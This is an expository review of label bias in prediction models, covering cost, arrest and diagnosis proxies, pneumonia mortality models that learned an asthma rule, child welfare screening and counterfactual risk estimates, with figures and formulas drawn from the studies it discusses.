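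More than half of the gap remains, and could come from damage that X-rays do not show or from causes outside the knee. The new label also records pain under whatever treatment each patient was having, so a patient on strong painkillers may report less pain than they would without them. Grote and Keeling point out that the new measure might make more Black patients eligible for surgery instead of opioids. A pain score cannot be used to tell whether surgery would help them.

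### Heart disease and diabetes

A label can also be too narrow. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues describe how heart risk scores changed for this reason. An early score, the Framingham Risk Score, predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients. But it ignored heart failure, which Black patients have more often, so it was a poor measure of their overall risk. Researchers later built scores with broader labels, and the recent PREVENT equations include heart failure.

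Switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer American adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and would affect a larger share of Black adults than white adults. The broader label may not be the cause, because PREVENT also dropped race as an input, and the score it replaces overestimated risk in every group.

A label that is closer to what patients care about can introduce a new disparity. Some lung cancer models predict how many years of life screening would add, instead of who will get cancer. People with a lower life expectancy have fewer years to gain. Black Americans have a lower life expectancy, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live.

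Coots and colleagues trained models to predict diabetes risk using data on about 18,000 people from a US health survey. The survey gives participants a blood test and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and the study's label combines the two. They warn that a label based only on diagnosis could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care, but they did not train a model on that label to see by how much.

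Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and that doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in one group and 50% in the other. A model trained on diagnoses learns rates of 8% and 5%. This error might not change who is advised to get a blood test, because guidelines recommend one for anyone whose estimated risk is above 1.5%. Coots and colleagues found something similar when they compared a model that used race with one that did not. The model without race had clear errors for every group, but 94% of people got the same recommendation from both models, and the estimated overall benefit of screening differed by only 0.2%.

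If everyone above a threshold can have the test, an error matters only for people near the threshold. A care management program with a fixed number of places has to rank patients, so the same error can give one patient's place to another. This is one reason the cost label did so much harm.

Blood tests can also expose errors in models that doctors already use. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2023) reported on a study that checked three diabetes risk models against fasting blood tests from 9,987 adults. All three were miscalibrated by race. None of the adults had a diabetes diagnosis, so a check against diagnoses would have counted them all as healthy. The study does not show that the models' labels caused the errors, since a model can also fail because it was developed on a different population.

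Most hospitals have blood test results only for patients whose doctors ordered tests. Developers often count untested patients as healthy, which hides more illness in any group that doctors test less. University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* describes two ways to handle this for emergency patients. A developer can train the model only on tested patients, but it may then be inaccurate for less ill patients. The researchers instead wrote an algorithm that estimates, from race and vital signs such as blood pressure, which untested patients were probably ill. This keeps every patient in the data, but the accuracy of the new labels depends on the assumptions behind the estimates.

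### Arrests and the choice of features

Criminal justice has no measure of offending equivalent to the blood test. Tools such as COMPAS predict new arrests, and Coston cites work by Fogliato and colleagues (2021) that questions whether arrest is an equally good proxy for offending across racial groups. Using convictions instead would not solve this problem, because a conviction normally starts with an arrest.

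Researchers have measured a few offences independently of the police. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite one study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones. It found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighborhoods even after allowing for how much people sped. Another study used surveys and ethnographic observation to estimate who delivered drugs in Seattle. Black people who delivered drugs had a higher arrest rate than white people who did so, because of where the police concentrated their resources. Such studies show how arrest records are inaccurate for a particular group and offence, but they do not provide a new label for each defendant.

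A developer who must use arrests as the label can still choose the model's features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the usual advice to include as many features as possible can fail when the label is a proxy. The advice assumes that a good algorithm will ignore the useless ones.

In a hypothetical example, people in two districts commit 10 offences a year on average. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first district and a fifth in the second. Two people, one from each district, had 4 arrests each last year, which means that the first committed 8 offences and the second 20. If both move halfway back to the average next year, the first will commit 9 offences and have 4.5 arrests, while the second will commit 15 and have 3. A model that uses the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, even though that person will commit fewer offences. A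 model that ignores the district will give both people the same score, which is less misleading about their offending.

A short formula explains when this happens. Let V be the variance of the adjustment that a new feature makes to the predictions for people who are otherwise alike. Let C be the covariance between that adjustment and the true outcome. With unlimited data, adding the feature changes the mean squared error by

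V − 2C.

If the label is the true outcome, C equals V, and the error falls by V. If the label is a proxy, C can be less than half of V, and then the new feature makes the predictions worse. The team's main theorem covers the cases where C is zero or negative. They find that the usual advice still holds when a label differs from the truth only by random noise.

They also give developers a simpler rule for cases where the prediction changes linearly with the feature. A developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is positively related to the label and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. The developer can calculate the feature's relation to the label but needs an assumption to determine its relation to the true outcome.

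In simulated data, adding the neighborhood always improved predictions of arrest, but it worsened predictions of offending when neighborhood and offending were only weakly related. The team then used records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One model used age and earlier arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had gone on to offend, so the team simulated offending here too, under a range of assumptions about how much the area affected it.

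### Features that reveal the group

Features can also do harm by revealing who belongs to which group. To measure how this combines with bad labels, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data of several public datasets and left the test data alone. It also trained a second model to guess each person's group from the other features. The last three columns show how far the disadvantaged group's true positive rate fell below the other group's, in percentage points.

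| Dataset and groups | AUC for guessing the group | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women and men | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, women and men | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

When the features reveal the group, a model can learn to make fewer positive predictions for that group alone. Otherwise, it makes fewer for everyone, and the gap between the groups stays small. This is not very reassuring, because the true positive rate has fallen in both groups.

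More training data from the disadvantaged group did little to reduce the gap, and removing the group altogether barely changed it in most datasets. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were wrong, removing the group gave a smaller gap than keeping it in six of eight comparisons, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs. Even when no labels were changed, some could already be wrong. The COMPAS dataset records new arrests, so its test labels have all the faults of arrest as a label.

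The team combines three measures into what it calls a data bias profile. The first compares group sizes, the second measures how much worse a model separates positive from negative labels in the disadvantaged group, and the third is the AUC for predicting which group a person belongs to. A developer can calculate all three without clean labels. For married and unmarried people in the income data, the profile showed signs of label bias and features that strongly revealed group membership. Removing the most revealing feature made the model much fairer. In the employment data, both signs were weak, and removing the most revealing feature made almost no difference.

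The profile is more useful for deciding what to try than for proving that labels are biased. In the COMPAS data, the second measure barely rose as the team damaged more labels, and there are no thresholds for what counts as too much bias. The researchers also acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data about groups that really differ.

### Rubrics for reading applications

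Removing a revealing feature is easy in a table but much harder in essays and letters. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application, mostly between 10 and 17 points, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. To create a biased label, they raised men's scores and lowered women's scores by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5.

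Developers usually convert text into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent what a document contains. In this case the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. To measure the resulting bias, the team used language models to rewrite each application as a man's and as a woman's, changing names, pronouns and similar cues. Bias is the average difference between the two predicted scores, and it follows this formula:

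bias = bias when trained on true scores + 2b × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male)

The rewriting changed that probability by 91 percentage points, and the bias with true scores was −0.67. When b is 2.5, the same application should therefore score about 3.9 points higher for a man than for a woman. If the program had used these predictions to admit the top 20% of applicants, it would have admitted almost no women.

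The −0.67 means that the model favored women when its labels were correct. The officers probably had not favored women, because models with richer inputs showed almost no such bias. A likely explanation is that the embeddings missed some qualities that officers valued and that were more common among women, so the model used gender to make up for them. Isley and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why an Amazon hiring model penalized résumés containing the word "women's". Missing features could have caused that penalty instead of Amazon's past hiring decisions, which people usually blame. In that case, better labels would not have removed it.

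To fix this, the team replaced the embeddings with a rubric. Working with admissions staff, they listed 396 things that matter in an application. Most were about academic performance, and the rest were about essays, work history and recommendation letters. Language models then scored every application on each item in the list, which did not include gender.

Although the rubric model was trained on the same biased labels, it showed almost no bias in the rewriting test. At every value of b, it selected the best-qualified and most gender-balanced class of all the methods compared. Removing gender cues from the text before making the embeddings was less effective, because a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.81. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application admitted substantially fewer women, because it removed the 0.67 points that had compensated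 for missing information.

The rubric works for the same reason that leaving out the district can help in the arrest example. The embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric did, but the true scores less accurately.

The experiment favors the rubric in two ways. The admissions office helped write the rubric and also produced the scores treated as true, so the rubric contains nearly everything that went into those scores. The artificial bias also depended only on gender, whereas real bias can affect how officers value particular qualifications. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that if officers undervalue public service because more women do it, a rubric model will learn to undervalue it too. The experiment also did not test whether the officers' scores identify the applicants who would do well in the program.

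### When people disagree about the label

Admissions scores are human judgments, and two officers may score the same application differently. Chew and colleagues provide a way to investigate such disagreements by treating labelling as a measurement with several sources of error. An extended version of their model lets each person have their own idea of the correct answer.

The study used 500 pairs of sentences. Four people labeled each pair by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

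When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. Some of this link comes from the method, because the team identified ambiguous items partly from how people had labelled them. When an error meant a label that the person who gave it later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. People tended to stand by their reading of an unclear sentence even when others disagreed with it.

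Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but their figures are mixed. They analyzed how often one person accepted another's label, and estimated a variance of 0.94 between items, 0.02 between the people who wrote the labels and 0.23 between particular pairs of people. By their criterion, if individual truths described the task better, the last two variances should be much larger than the first. The variance between the people judging the labels was large, at 1.16, but four people are very few for estimating how people differ.

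The reason labellers disagree affects what a developer should pay for. If the items are hard, clearer instructions and more labellers will bring the labels closer to the truth. But if the labellers have different standards, a majority vote shows only which standard is most common among those the developer hired.

### Testing for the wrong target

The admissions model that failed Coston's test of discriminant validity for race used law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. It did this poorly, with an AUC of 0.63, but its predictions separated white from non-white students with an AUC of 0.89. In the test, race was the best predicted of four outcomes for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race also failed the test, even though its predictions were less closely correlated with race than with any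 measure of success.

The test's comparison of outcomes is flawed because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model with no information about individual students would have a mean squared error of 0.065 if it gave everyone a 93% chance of being white, but 0.25 if it gave everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades. The test rescales the model's scores for each outcome before comparing errors, but that doesn't remove this difference, so even a random score would seem to predict race better than grades. This may be why the model trained to hide race failed. The AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so it is better evidence that the original model's scores contained information about race.

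The same problem affects the test of COMPAS. Coston treated a new arrest as the acceptable outcome, and being Black or under 25 as impermissible ones. COMPAS narrowly failed on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. It clearly failed on age, but even among the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, only a third were under 25. The AUCs were 0.70 for a new arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. These figures still give some reason to worry that the score mostly identifies young defendants.

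Coston stresses that a model can predict arrests better than it predicts age or race even if arrest is a poor proxy for offending. Passing the test would therefore not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime.

### When there is no second measure

Developers need a better measure for at least some people to replace a label, such as the knee patients' questionnaires or the survey's blood tests. If they correct the existing label instead, they need to know how it errs and be able to justify that account. Isley and colleagues could show that their rubric worked because they had added the bias themselves and still had the original scores. An admissions office that suspects bias in its real scores has no version without that bias to compare them with.

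If developers have neither, they cannot tell which of two models predicts the target more accurately. One analyst may leave out whether a defendant lives in a heavily policed district, assuming it has little effect on offending, while another keeps it in, assuming the effect is large. Their models will rank some defendants in opposite orders, and arrest records cannot show which analyst is right, however many there are. Developers can publish the results under both assumptions and tell judges that the scores predict arrests, not crimes. If a model keeps failing the discriminant validity test, Coston recommends reconsidering whether the original problem is suitable for prediction.

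## Correct records that still mislead

The pneumonia models of the 1990s show that a model trained on deaths can still mislead doctors, even though it should avoid most of the problems with arrest data. Hospitals record deaths far more reliably than the police record crimes.

### A database of hospital patients

Researchers in the pneumonia project, centred on the University of Pittsburgh, wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The features were 46 facts about each patient, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days,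 as about 11% did.

The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They judged each model by how many of the patients predicted to survive had died. With every method, fewer than 1.5% of the patients in the lowest-risk 30% or so died.

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) fitted the evaluation more closely to the doctors' decision. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients whom a model called low-risk, so the team penalized a missed death more heavily than an unnecessary admission. When the penalty for a missed death was 30 times as large, the model called 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. It matched only 45% of the labels, compared with 90% for a model with equal penalties, but it came much closer to the death rate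 the doctors wanted.

However, all 1,521 of these patients had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged assuming that such patients would be no more likely to die at home. That assumption fails for anyone whose risk was low because of their hospital care.

### The asthma rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's two datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a weight. On the other dataset, which had 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02.

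Tal cites the 0.86 as the network's accuracy in predicting deaths. It probably comes from the smaller dataset of 2,287 patients that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. The label in that dataset was a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication or certain admissions to intensive care. The mix-up hardly affects Tal's argument, because logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843 on the larger dataset, and a lead of 0.02 over it puts the network at about 0.86 there too.

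The warning came from a less accurate program that learned readable if-then rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the program learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. When the team asked the doctors about this, they said that asthma was a serious risk factor but that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and treated them aggressively.

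The team decided not to use the neural network on patients, since it had surely learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could change its asthma weight by hand.

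Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features, and its AUC was 0.857. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these last two patterns, which the researchers suspect have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result for a common blood test of kidney function, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked well.

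### Why better death records would not have helped

The death label was flawed because it counted patients who left hospital alive as survivors, even if they died at home the next day. Checking death certificates would correct this, but the asthma pattern would probably remain, because the asthmatic patients in these hospitals really did die less often. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same hospitals would only confirm the pattern.

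Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing their model by flattening the asthma curve or redrawing it by hand. Flattening it gives asthmatics the same risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if the doctors were right. Redrawing it requires someone to say how much asthma raises the risk at home, and these records contain no patients treated at home. They also warn that deleting asthma from the data doesn't fix the problem, probably because related features such as wheezing carry much of the same pattern.

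Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check their assumption on the project's smaller dataset, which did include patients treated at home. This check would help only partly, because doctors had chosen which patients to send home.

### Was it the intensive care?

The 2015 paper states as fact that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care and that this lowered their risk. Caruana's later account is more cautious. The explanation came from a conversation with doctors, who said "probably" and also offered a second reason, that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner.

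If intensive care explains asthmatics' low death rate, those whom doctors send home will lose the benefit. But if the rate is low because asthmatics arrive earlier in the illness, they are less ill when the doctor sees them and would keep some of that advantage at home. The learned rule would then be partly right.

Studies of other infections give some reason to think that asthmatics differ in more than their access to intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed 2,469 people with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care, so access to it can't explain differences in their death rates. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. But these are raw death rates, only 125 patients had stable asthma, and 35.3% of the 17 patients having an asthma attack died.

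The evidence on asthma and COVID-19 mortality is mixed. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Spanish studies, found that hospital patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death than those without. A wider review, *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, concluded only that asthma was not associated with higher mortality.

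None of these studies tests whether intensive care explains the pneumonia pattern, and better care could explain some of their results too. The pneumonia case is therefore good evidence that an accurate model can learn a pattern that is unsafe to use for admissions, but much weaker evidence about how much of that pattern intensive care caused. It also gives no estimate of an asthmatic patient's risk at home.

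### Screening calls about children

US child welfare agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" each call, which opens an investigation, or screen it out. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) studied over 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data included more than 1,000 features per call, such as the type of allegation, the worker's own ratings of risk and danger, and the family's history with county services.

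The call worker needs to know how likely further trouble is if nobody investigates. If past investigations greatly helped a certain kind of family, an ordinary model trained on recorded outcomes will rate the next such family as low-risk. A worker who trusted the score would screen out the families that investigations help most.

Earlier work on such tools had predicted whether the county would place a child outside the home. The county records this outcome only for families it investigates, not for those whose calls it screens out. Lenders have the same gap for rejected applicants, and Coston and colleagues cite work by Kallus and Zhou showing that the usual fairness corrections do not achieve parity when the training data leave out such people. Placement is especially unsuitable here because it is missing for the families who show what happens without an investigation. The team instead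 used as its label whether anyone called the hotline about the family again within six months, which the county records for everyone.

They trained two models using random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The ordinary model learned from all calls. The counterfactual model learned only from calls that workers had screened out, so it estimated the risk without an investigation. This assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that every kind of call had some chance of being screened out. The researchers think the first assumption may be reasonable, because the data include most of what call workers use to decide, but they cannot test it. The data would omit a caller's frightened tone, for example, if the worker's ratings did not reflect it.

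Testing the models is harder, because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. The team used doubly robust estimation, which gives each call an estimated outcome:

s + (1 − T)(Y − s) / (1 − π)

Here s is the predicted risk without an investigation, and π is the estimated probability that workers investigate such a call. T is 1 if they investigated and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if someone called again and 0 if not.

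Suppose the model predicts a risk of 30% for 100 similar calls, the true risk is 40%, and workers investigate half of the calls. The 50 investigated calls each get the value 0.3. Of the 50 screened-out calls, the 20 with a second call get 0.3 + 0.7/0.5 = 1.7, and the other 30 get 0.3 − 0.3/0.5 = −0.3. The average of all 100 values is 0.4, the true risk, although none of the values makes sense as an outcome for a single family. The method is called doubly robust because the average is correct if either the predictions or the investigation probabilities are correct.

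Which model came out ahead depended on the test. The ordinary model looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes. The two models were about equal when tested on screened-out calls alone. When tested with doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model ranked calls better and gave more accurate probabilities, while the ordinary model underestimated risk.

The last test depends partly on the counterfactual model because it uses that model's predictions to help fill in the investigated families' outcomes, so hidden confounders would bias both. The team therefore also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions. Among investigated families, the ordinary model's scores predicted placement with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the counterfactual model's with an AUC of 0.62. If workers screened in the half of calls with the highest scores, they would catch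 73% of the cases that ended in placement using the counterfactual model and just over half using the ordinary model, about what random selection would achieve.

This is the best evidence in the study, because neither model was trained on placements. But it depends on social workers being good judges of risk. If they remove children from some families too readily, a model that agrees with them will look better than it is. An AUC of 0.62 is also modest.

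### Fairness measured against the wrong outcome

The choice of outcome also changed the fairness results. The counterfactual model seemed to be calibrated differently for Black and white families when evaluated against the recorded outcomes. The researchers attribute this to call workers investigating Black families more often, which lowered the recorded rate of second calls. When evaluated against the doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model was well calibrated for both groups, and the ordinary model underestimated risk for both.

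The team tested a fairness correction on simulated data because error rates in the county's data were already balanced by race. The two simulated groups had the same risk without treatment, and treatment cut that risk by 90%. One group received treatment 71% of the time and the other 40%. The team then adjusted the counterfactual model's scores to equalize error rates on the recorded outcomes. In the table, the false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people who have the bad outcome, and the false positive rate is the average score among those who do not.

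| | Group treated more often | Group treated less often |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, recorded outcomes, before | 58% | 56% |
| False negative rate, recorded outcomes, after | 63% | 63% |
| False negative rate, outcomes without treatment, before | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate, outcomes without treatment, after | 58% | 64% |
| False positive rate, outcomes without treatment, before | 33% | 33% |
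| False positive rate, outcomes without treatment, after | 30% | 34% |

The correction eliminated a gap of two percentage points in the recorded false negative rates but created a gap of six points in the rates for outcomes without treatment, which are the ones that matter for the decision. The new gap disadvantaged the group that had received less treatment, so the correction would have added to the original unfairness. Coston and colleagues prove that equal rates on recorded outcomes imply equal rates on outcomes without treatment only when certain quantities balance. They see no reason to expect that balance where treatment has depended on group membership.

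### Two gaps in one label

A second call to the hotline is an imperfect measure of harm to a child, because some children are harmed without anyone calling and some calls are mistaken. Families in contact with teachers, doctors and social workers often have more people around them who might call. The counterfactual model removes the effect of past investigations from its predictions, but it still predicts calls rather than harm.

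The investigation can also affect the label in ways that have nothing to do with the child's safety. More professionals may notice a family under investigation and report smaller problems. Neighbours may stop calling because they assume the county is dealing with the problem. In either case, the label would have different error rates for investigated and screened-out families, as the cost label did for patients inside and outside the care program.

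Placement is arguably closer to serious harm, though it is also a proxy because it records an agency's decision. The team gave it up for a label that exists for every family. Developers may often face this choice, because the most informative outcomes about harm tend to come from investigations.

### Disease that doctors find late

A medical record can also mislead when it correctly shows that a patient has not been diagnosed. Early kidney disease causes no symptoms, so doctors are unlikely to find it unless they test the patient's urine, and they test some patients much more often than others.

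Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, tried to correct for differences in how often doctors test patients. Their method targets the probability that a patient would be diagnosed if tested as often as a well-monitored reference group at the same stage of disease. Tal's target for skin cancer has the same form. Diabetes, for example, can both raise the risk of kidney disease and lead doctors to test for it more. The method aims to keep diabetes's effect on risk and remove its effect on testing.

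The team used a hidden Markov model, which describes a process whose stages nobody sees directly. Here, the stages are no disease, early disease and late disease. In each six-month period, a person may move to the next stage, and a doctor may test them. The main clue is the stage at which doctors find the disease. If they mostly find it late in one group, they are probably testing that group too little while the disease is early.

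A group could also have late diagnoses because its disease gets worse faster. The records can't easily separate these explanations, so the team assumes that the disease progresses at the same rate in everyone. It also assumes that:

- tests are never wrong;
- people with late disease are equally likely to be tested, whatever their group;
- testing rates stay constant over time;
- progression from one stage to the next depends on the current stage and not on how long the person has been in it.

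The fitted model estimates how likely each undiagnosed person would have been to get a diagnosis if tested at the reference group's rate. The team randomly drew new outcomes for these people using those probabilities, left existing diagnoses unchanged, and trained an ordinary prediction model on the resulting data.

They applied the method to 123,460 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Diabetes multiplied the odds of having a urine test in any six-month period by about ten. The model estimated that doctors had diagnosed only 58% of people with kidney disease by the end of five years, but 80% of those who also had diabetes. If both groups had been tested equally, people without diabetes would have had 1.55 times as many diagnoses as a standard model predicted, and people with diabetes 1.13 times as many. The ratio of diagnoses under equal testing to the corrected model's predictions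 was 1.01 in both groups.

The hidden Markov model had filled in many of the diagnoses in the comparison that gave 1.01, so that figure shows that the final model reproduces the filled-in data, but not that those data are right. In simulations where the team knew the true disease status, the method reduced the ratio for the undertested group from 1.34 to about 1. When the simulated tests missed some cases, the ratio fell only to 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the method predicted too many cases, with a ratio of 0.90. Earlier studies had found a similar rate of progression and a similar share of undiagnosed patients, which gives the kidney results some outside support.

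The choice of reference group is debatable. The team describes it as white men with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease who live outside the most deprived areas. But according to the fitted model, doctors tested non-white and more deprived patients somewhat more often, so this was not the most closely monitored group. The paper's formula for the reference rate also sets the diabetes and high blood pressure terms to zero, which would normally describe people without those conditions. The team probably calculated the rate for the group it described in words, since the correction raised predicted risks.

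Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues concede that their imagined change in testing is "not necessarily well-defined". They suggest interpreting it as a change in how the health system decides whom to test. That could still mean several different policies, such as posting urine kits to people without diabetes or inviting them to the regular check-ups that diabetic patients get. Check-ups might also lead to treatment that slows kidney disease, so these two policies could produce different numbers of diagnoses at the same testing rate.

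### "Untreated" and "do nothing"

Doctors in the UK use predictions of ten-year cardiovascular risk to help decide who should take statins and to encourage healthier habits. Some patients in the data used for these predictions were already taking preventive drugs, and others started later.

Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, built several models from the records of four million people and illustrated them with Jane, a hypothetical 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and raised blood pressure. An ordinary model puts her risk at 17.7% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 15.3% if she doesn't. The drugs look harmful, most likely because doctors prescribe them to people at higher risk. When the researchers replaced the model's estimate of the drugs' effect with one from published research, her predicted risk was lower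 with the drugs (12.8%) than without them (17.3%).

A doctor who asks what will happen "if we do nothing" could mean at least three things:

- the patient takes no blood pressure drugs for the next ten years;
- the patient continues with whatever treatment they have now;
- doctors treat the patient as they usually treat such people, which may mean starting drugs in a few years.

The first two meanings are much the same for someone like Jane, who takes no drugs yet, but for someone already on blood pressure drugs, the first means stopping them. About 8% of the women and 7% of the men in the data were taking such drugs at the start. A model of untreated risk would overstate these patients' risk if their doctor took its prediction to mean the risk with no change in treatment. An ordinary model comes closest to the third meaning.

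Sperrin and colleagues built some models to predict untreated risk and others to predict risk under current treatment. Because these targets differ, they could not test all the models against the same outcomes. One model of untreated risk scored 0.880 on a measure of ranking similar to the AUC, and the best model of risk under current treatment scored 0.871, but the higher score does not make the first model better.

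Treatment can also distort a model's features. Suppose Jane starts the drugs and returns three months later with her systolic blood pressure down from 140 to 120. The model first predicted a 12.8% risk on treatment and now predicts 11.1%, although the first prediction already assumed she would take the drugs. It counts the benefit twice, once because she takes the drugs and again because her blood pressure is lower. The researchers fixed this by using her pre-treatment blood pressure at every visit. Her predicted risk on the drugs is then 13.0% both times.

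### Checking an outcome that nobody observed

Sperrin and colleagues ask separately whether the treatment effects assumed by such models are right, and whether the predicted risks are accurate if those effects are right. To answer the second question, they calculated when each patient would have had a heart attack or stroke under a given treatment, using the same published effects they had built into the models. Most of the models were well calibrated against these calculated outcomes, but that can't show that the effects were right.

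For the first question, they tried a method that follows only patients who keep to one course of treatment and weights them to represent everyone. Their preferred model seemed miscalibrated by this test, but the test was unreliable because a few patients had enormous weights. When the team used the same assumptions to estimate the treatments' effects from the records, the estimates came out in the wrong direction, which suggests hidden confounding. The researchers could recognize this error because other studies had already measured the treatments' effects. A hospital that wants to know how asthmatics with pneumonia would fare at home may have no comparable studies to check its estimates against.

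Retrospective data can show that a prediction depends on how people were treated, and how much the prediction changes under other assumptions. They can also provide evidence against a model that conflicts with the records, as the placement records did in Allegheny County. They can't confirm what would have happened to the same people under a different decision.

For kidney disease, a clinic could partly answer the question by testing a random sample of people without a diagnosis, but further tests would not do the same for the pneumonia patients. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that predictions of who could safely stay at home would need careful validation, preferably in randomized trials.

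## Simulations and randomized trials

A randomized trial assigns treatment at random, so the untreated group shows how the treated group would have fared, on average, without it. In a simulation, researchers generate each person's outcome both with and without treatment, so they can check a prediction against the outcome that real records would lack. These designs come closest to testing whether better labels are enough.

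### A simulation in which both outcomes are known

Guerdan and colleagues tested their method, which corrects for faulty labels and past treatment together, in a simulation. Each simulated person had a single feature, a risk without treatment, and an often very different risk with it. The chance of treatment rose with the feature, from 15% to 85%. The team then added errors to the labels of untreated people, with false positive and false negative rates that always totaled 40%.

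Every model predicted whether a person would have the outcome without treatment. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with 60,000 samples, averaged over 10 runs. Each column heading gives the label's false positive rate and then its false negative rate.

| Model | 0%, 40% | 10%, 30% | 20%, 20% | 30%, 10% | 40%, 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels, treatment ignored | 54 | 53 | 55 | 56 | 47 |
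| Perfect labels, treatment ignored | 62 | 61 | 60 | 61 | 61 |
| Faulty labels, treatment modelled | 51 | 68 | 75 | 68 | 62 |
| Both corrected, error rates known | 74 | 73 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| Both corrected, error rates estimated | 69 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 65 |
| Ideal model | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

The ideal model learns from everyone's true untreated outcome. It still gets only 77% right because the outcomes are partly random.

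The model with perfect labels tests Tal's claim most directly. If a developer corrected every label and changed nothing else, the model would still score about 16 points below the ideal. More data would not help much, since this model had stopped improving by 50,000 samples. The size of the shortfall depends on the risks the team chose, so the result shows that the same-kind gap can be large but does not measure its size in any hospital.

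Modelling treatment while treating faulty labels as correct worked well only when the false positive and false negative rates were equal. If both are 20%, a true risk of 50% becomes a recorded risk of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 50%. True risks above 50% also stay above 50% when recorded, so the model's yes-or-no predictions are right even though its percentages are wrong (a true risk of 90% becomes 74%). If the label has no false positives but misses 40% of cases, the recorded risk is only 60% of the true risk, and the model wrongly predicts no for people whose true risk is between 50% and 83%. With 40% false positives and no false negatives, it predicts yes for everyone whose true risk is above 17%.

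When the error rates were equal, the uncorrected labels did slightly better than the full correction. The correction makes the training penalties noisier, and in this case there were no wrong answers for it to fix.

These label errors would matter less to a program that only ranks people, because they were the same for every untreated person and so could not change the order, although ignoring treatment can change it.

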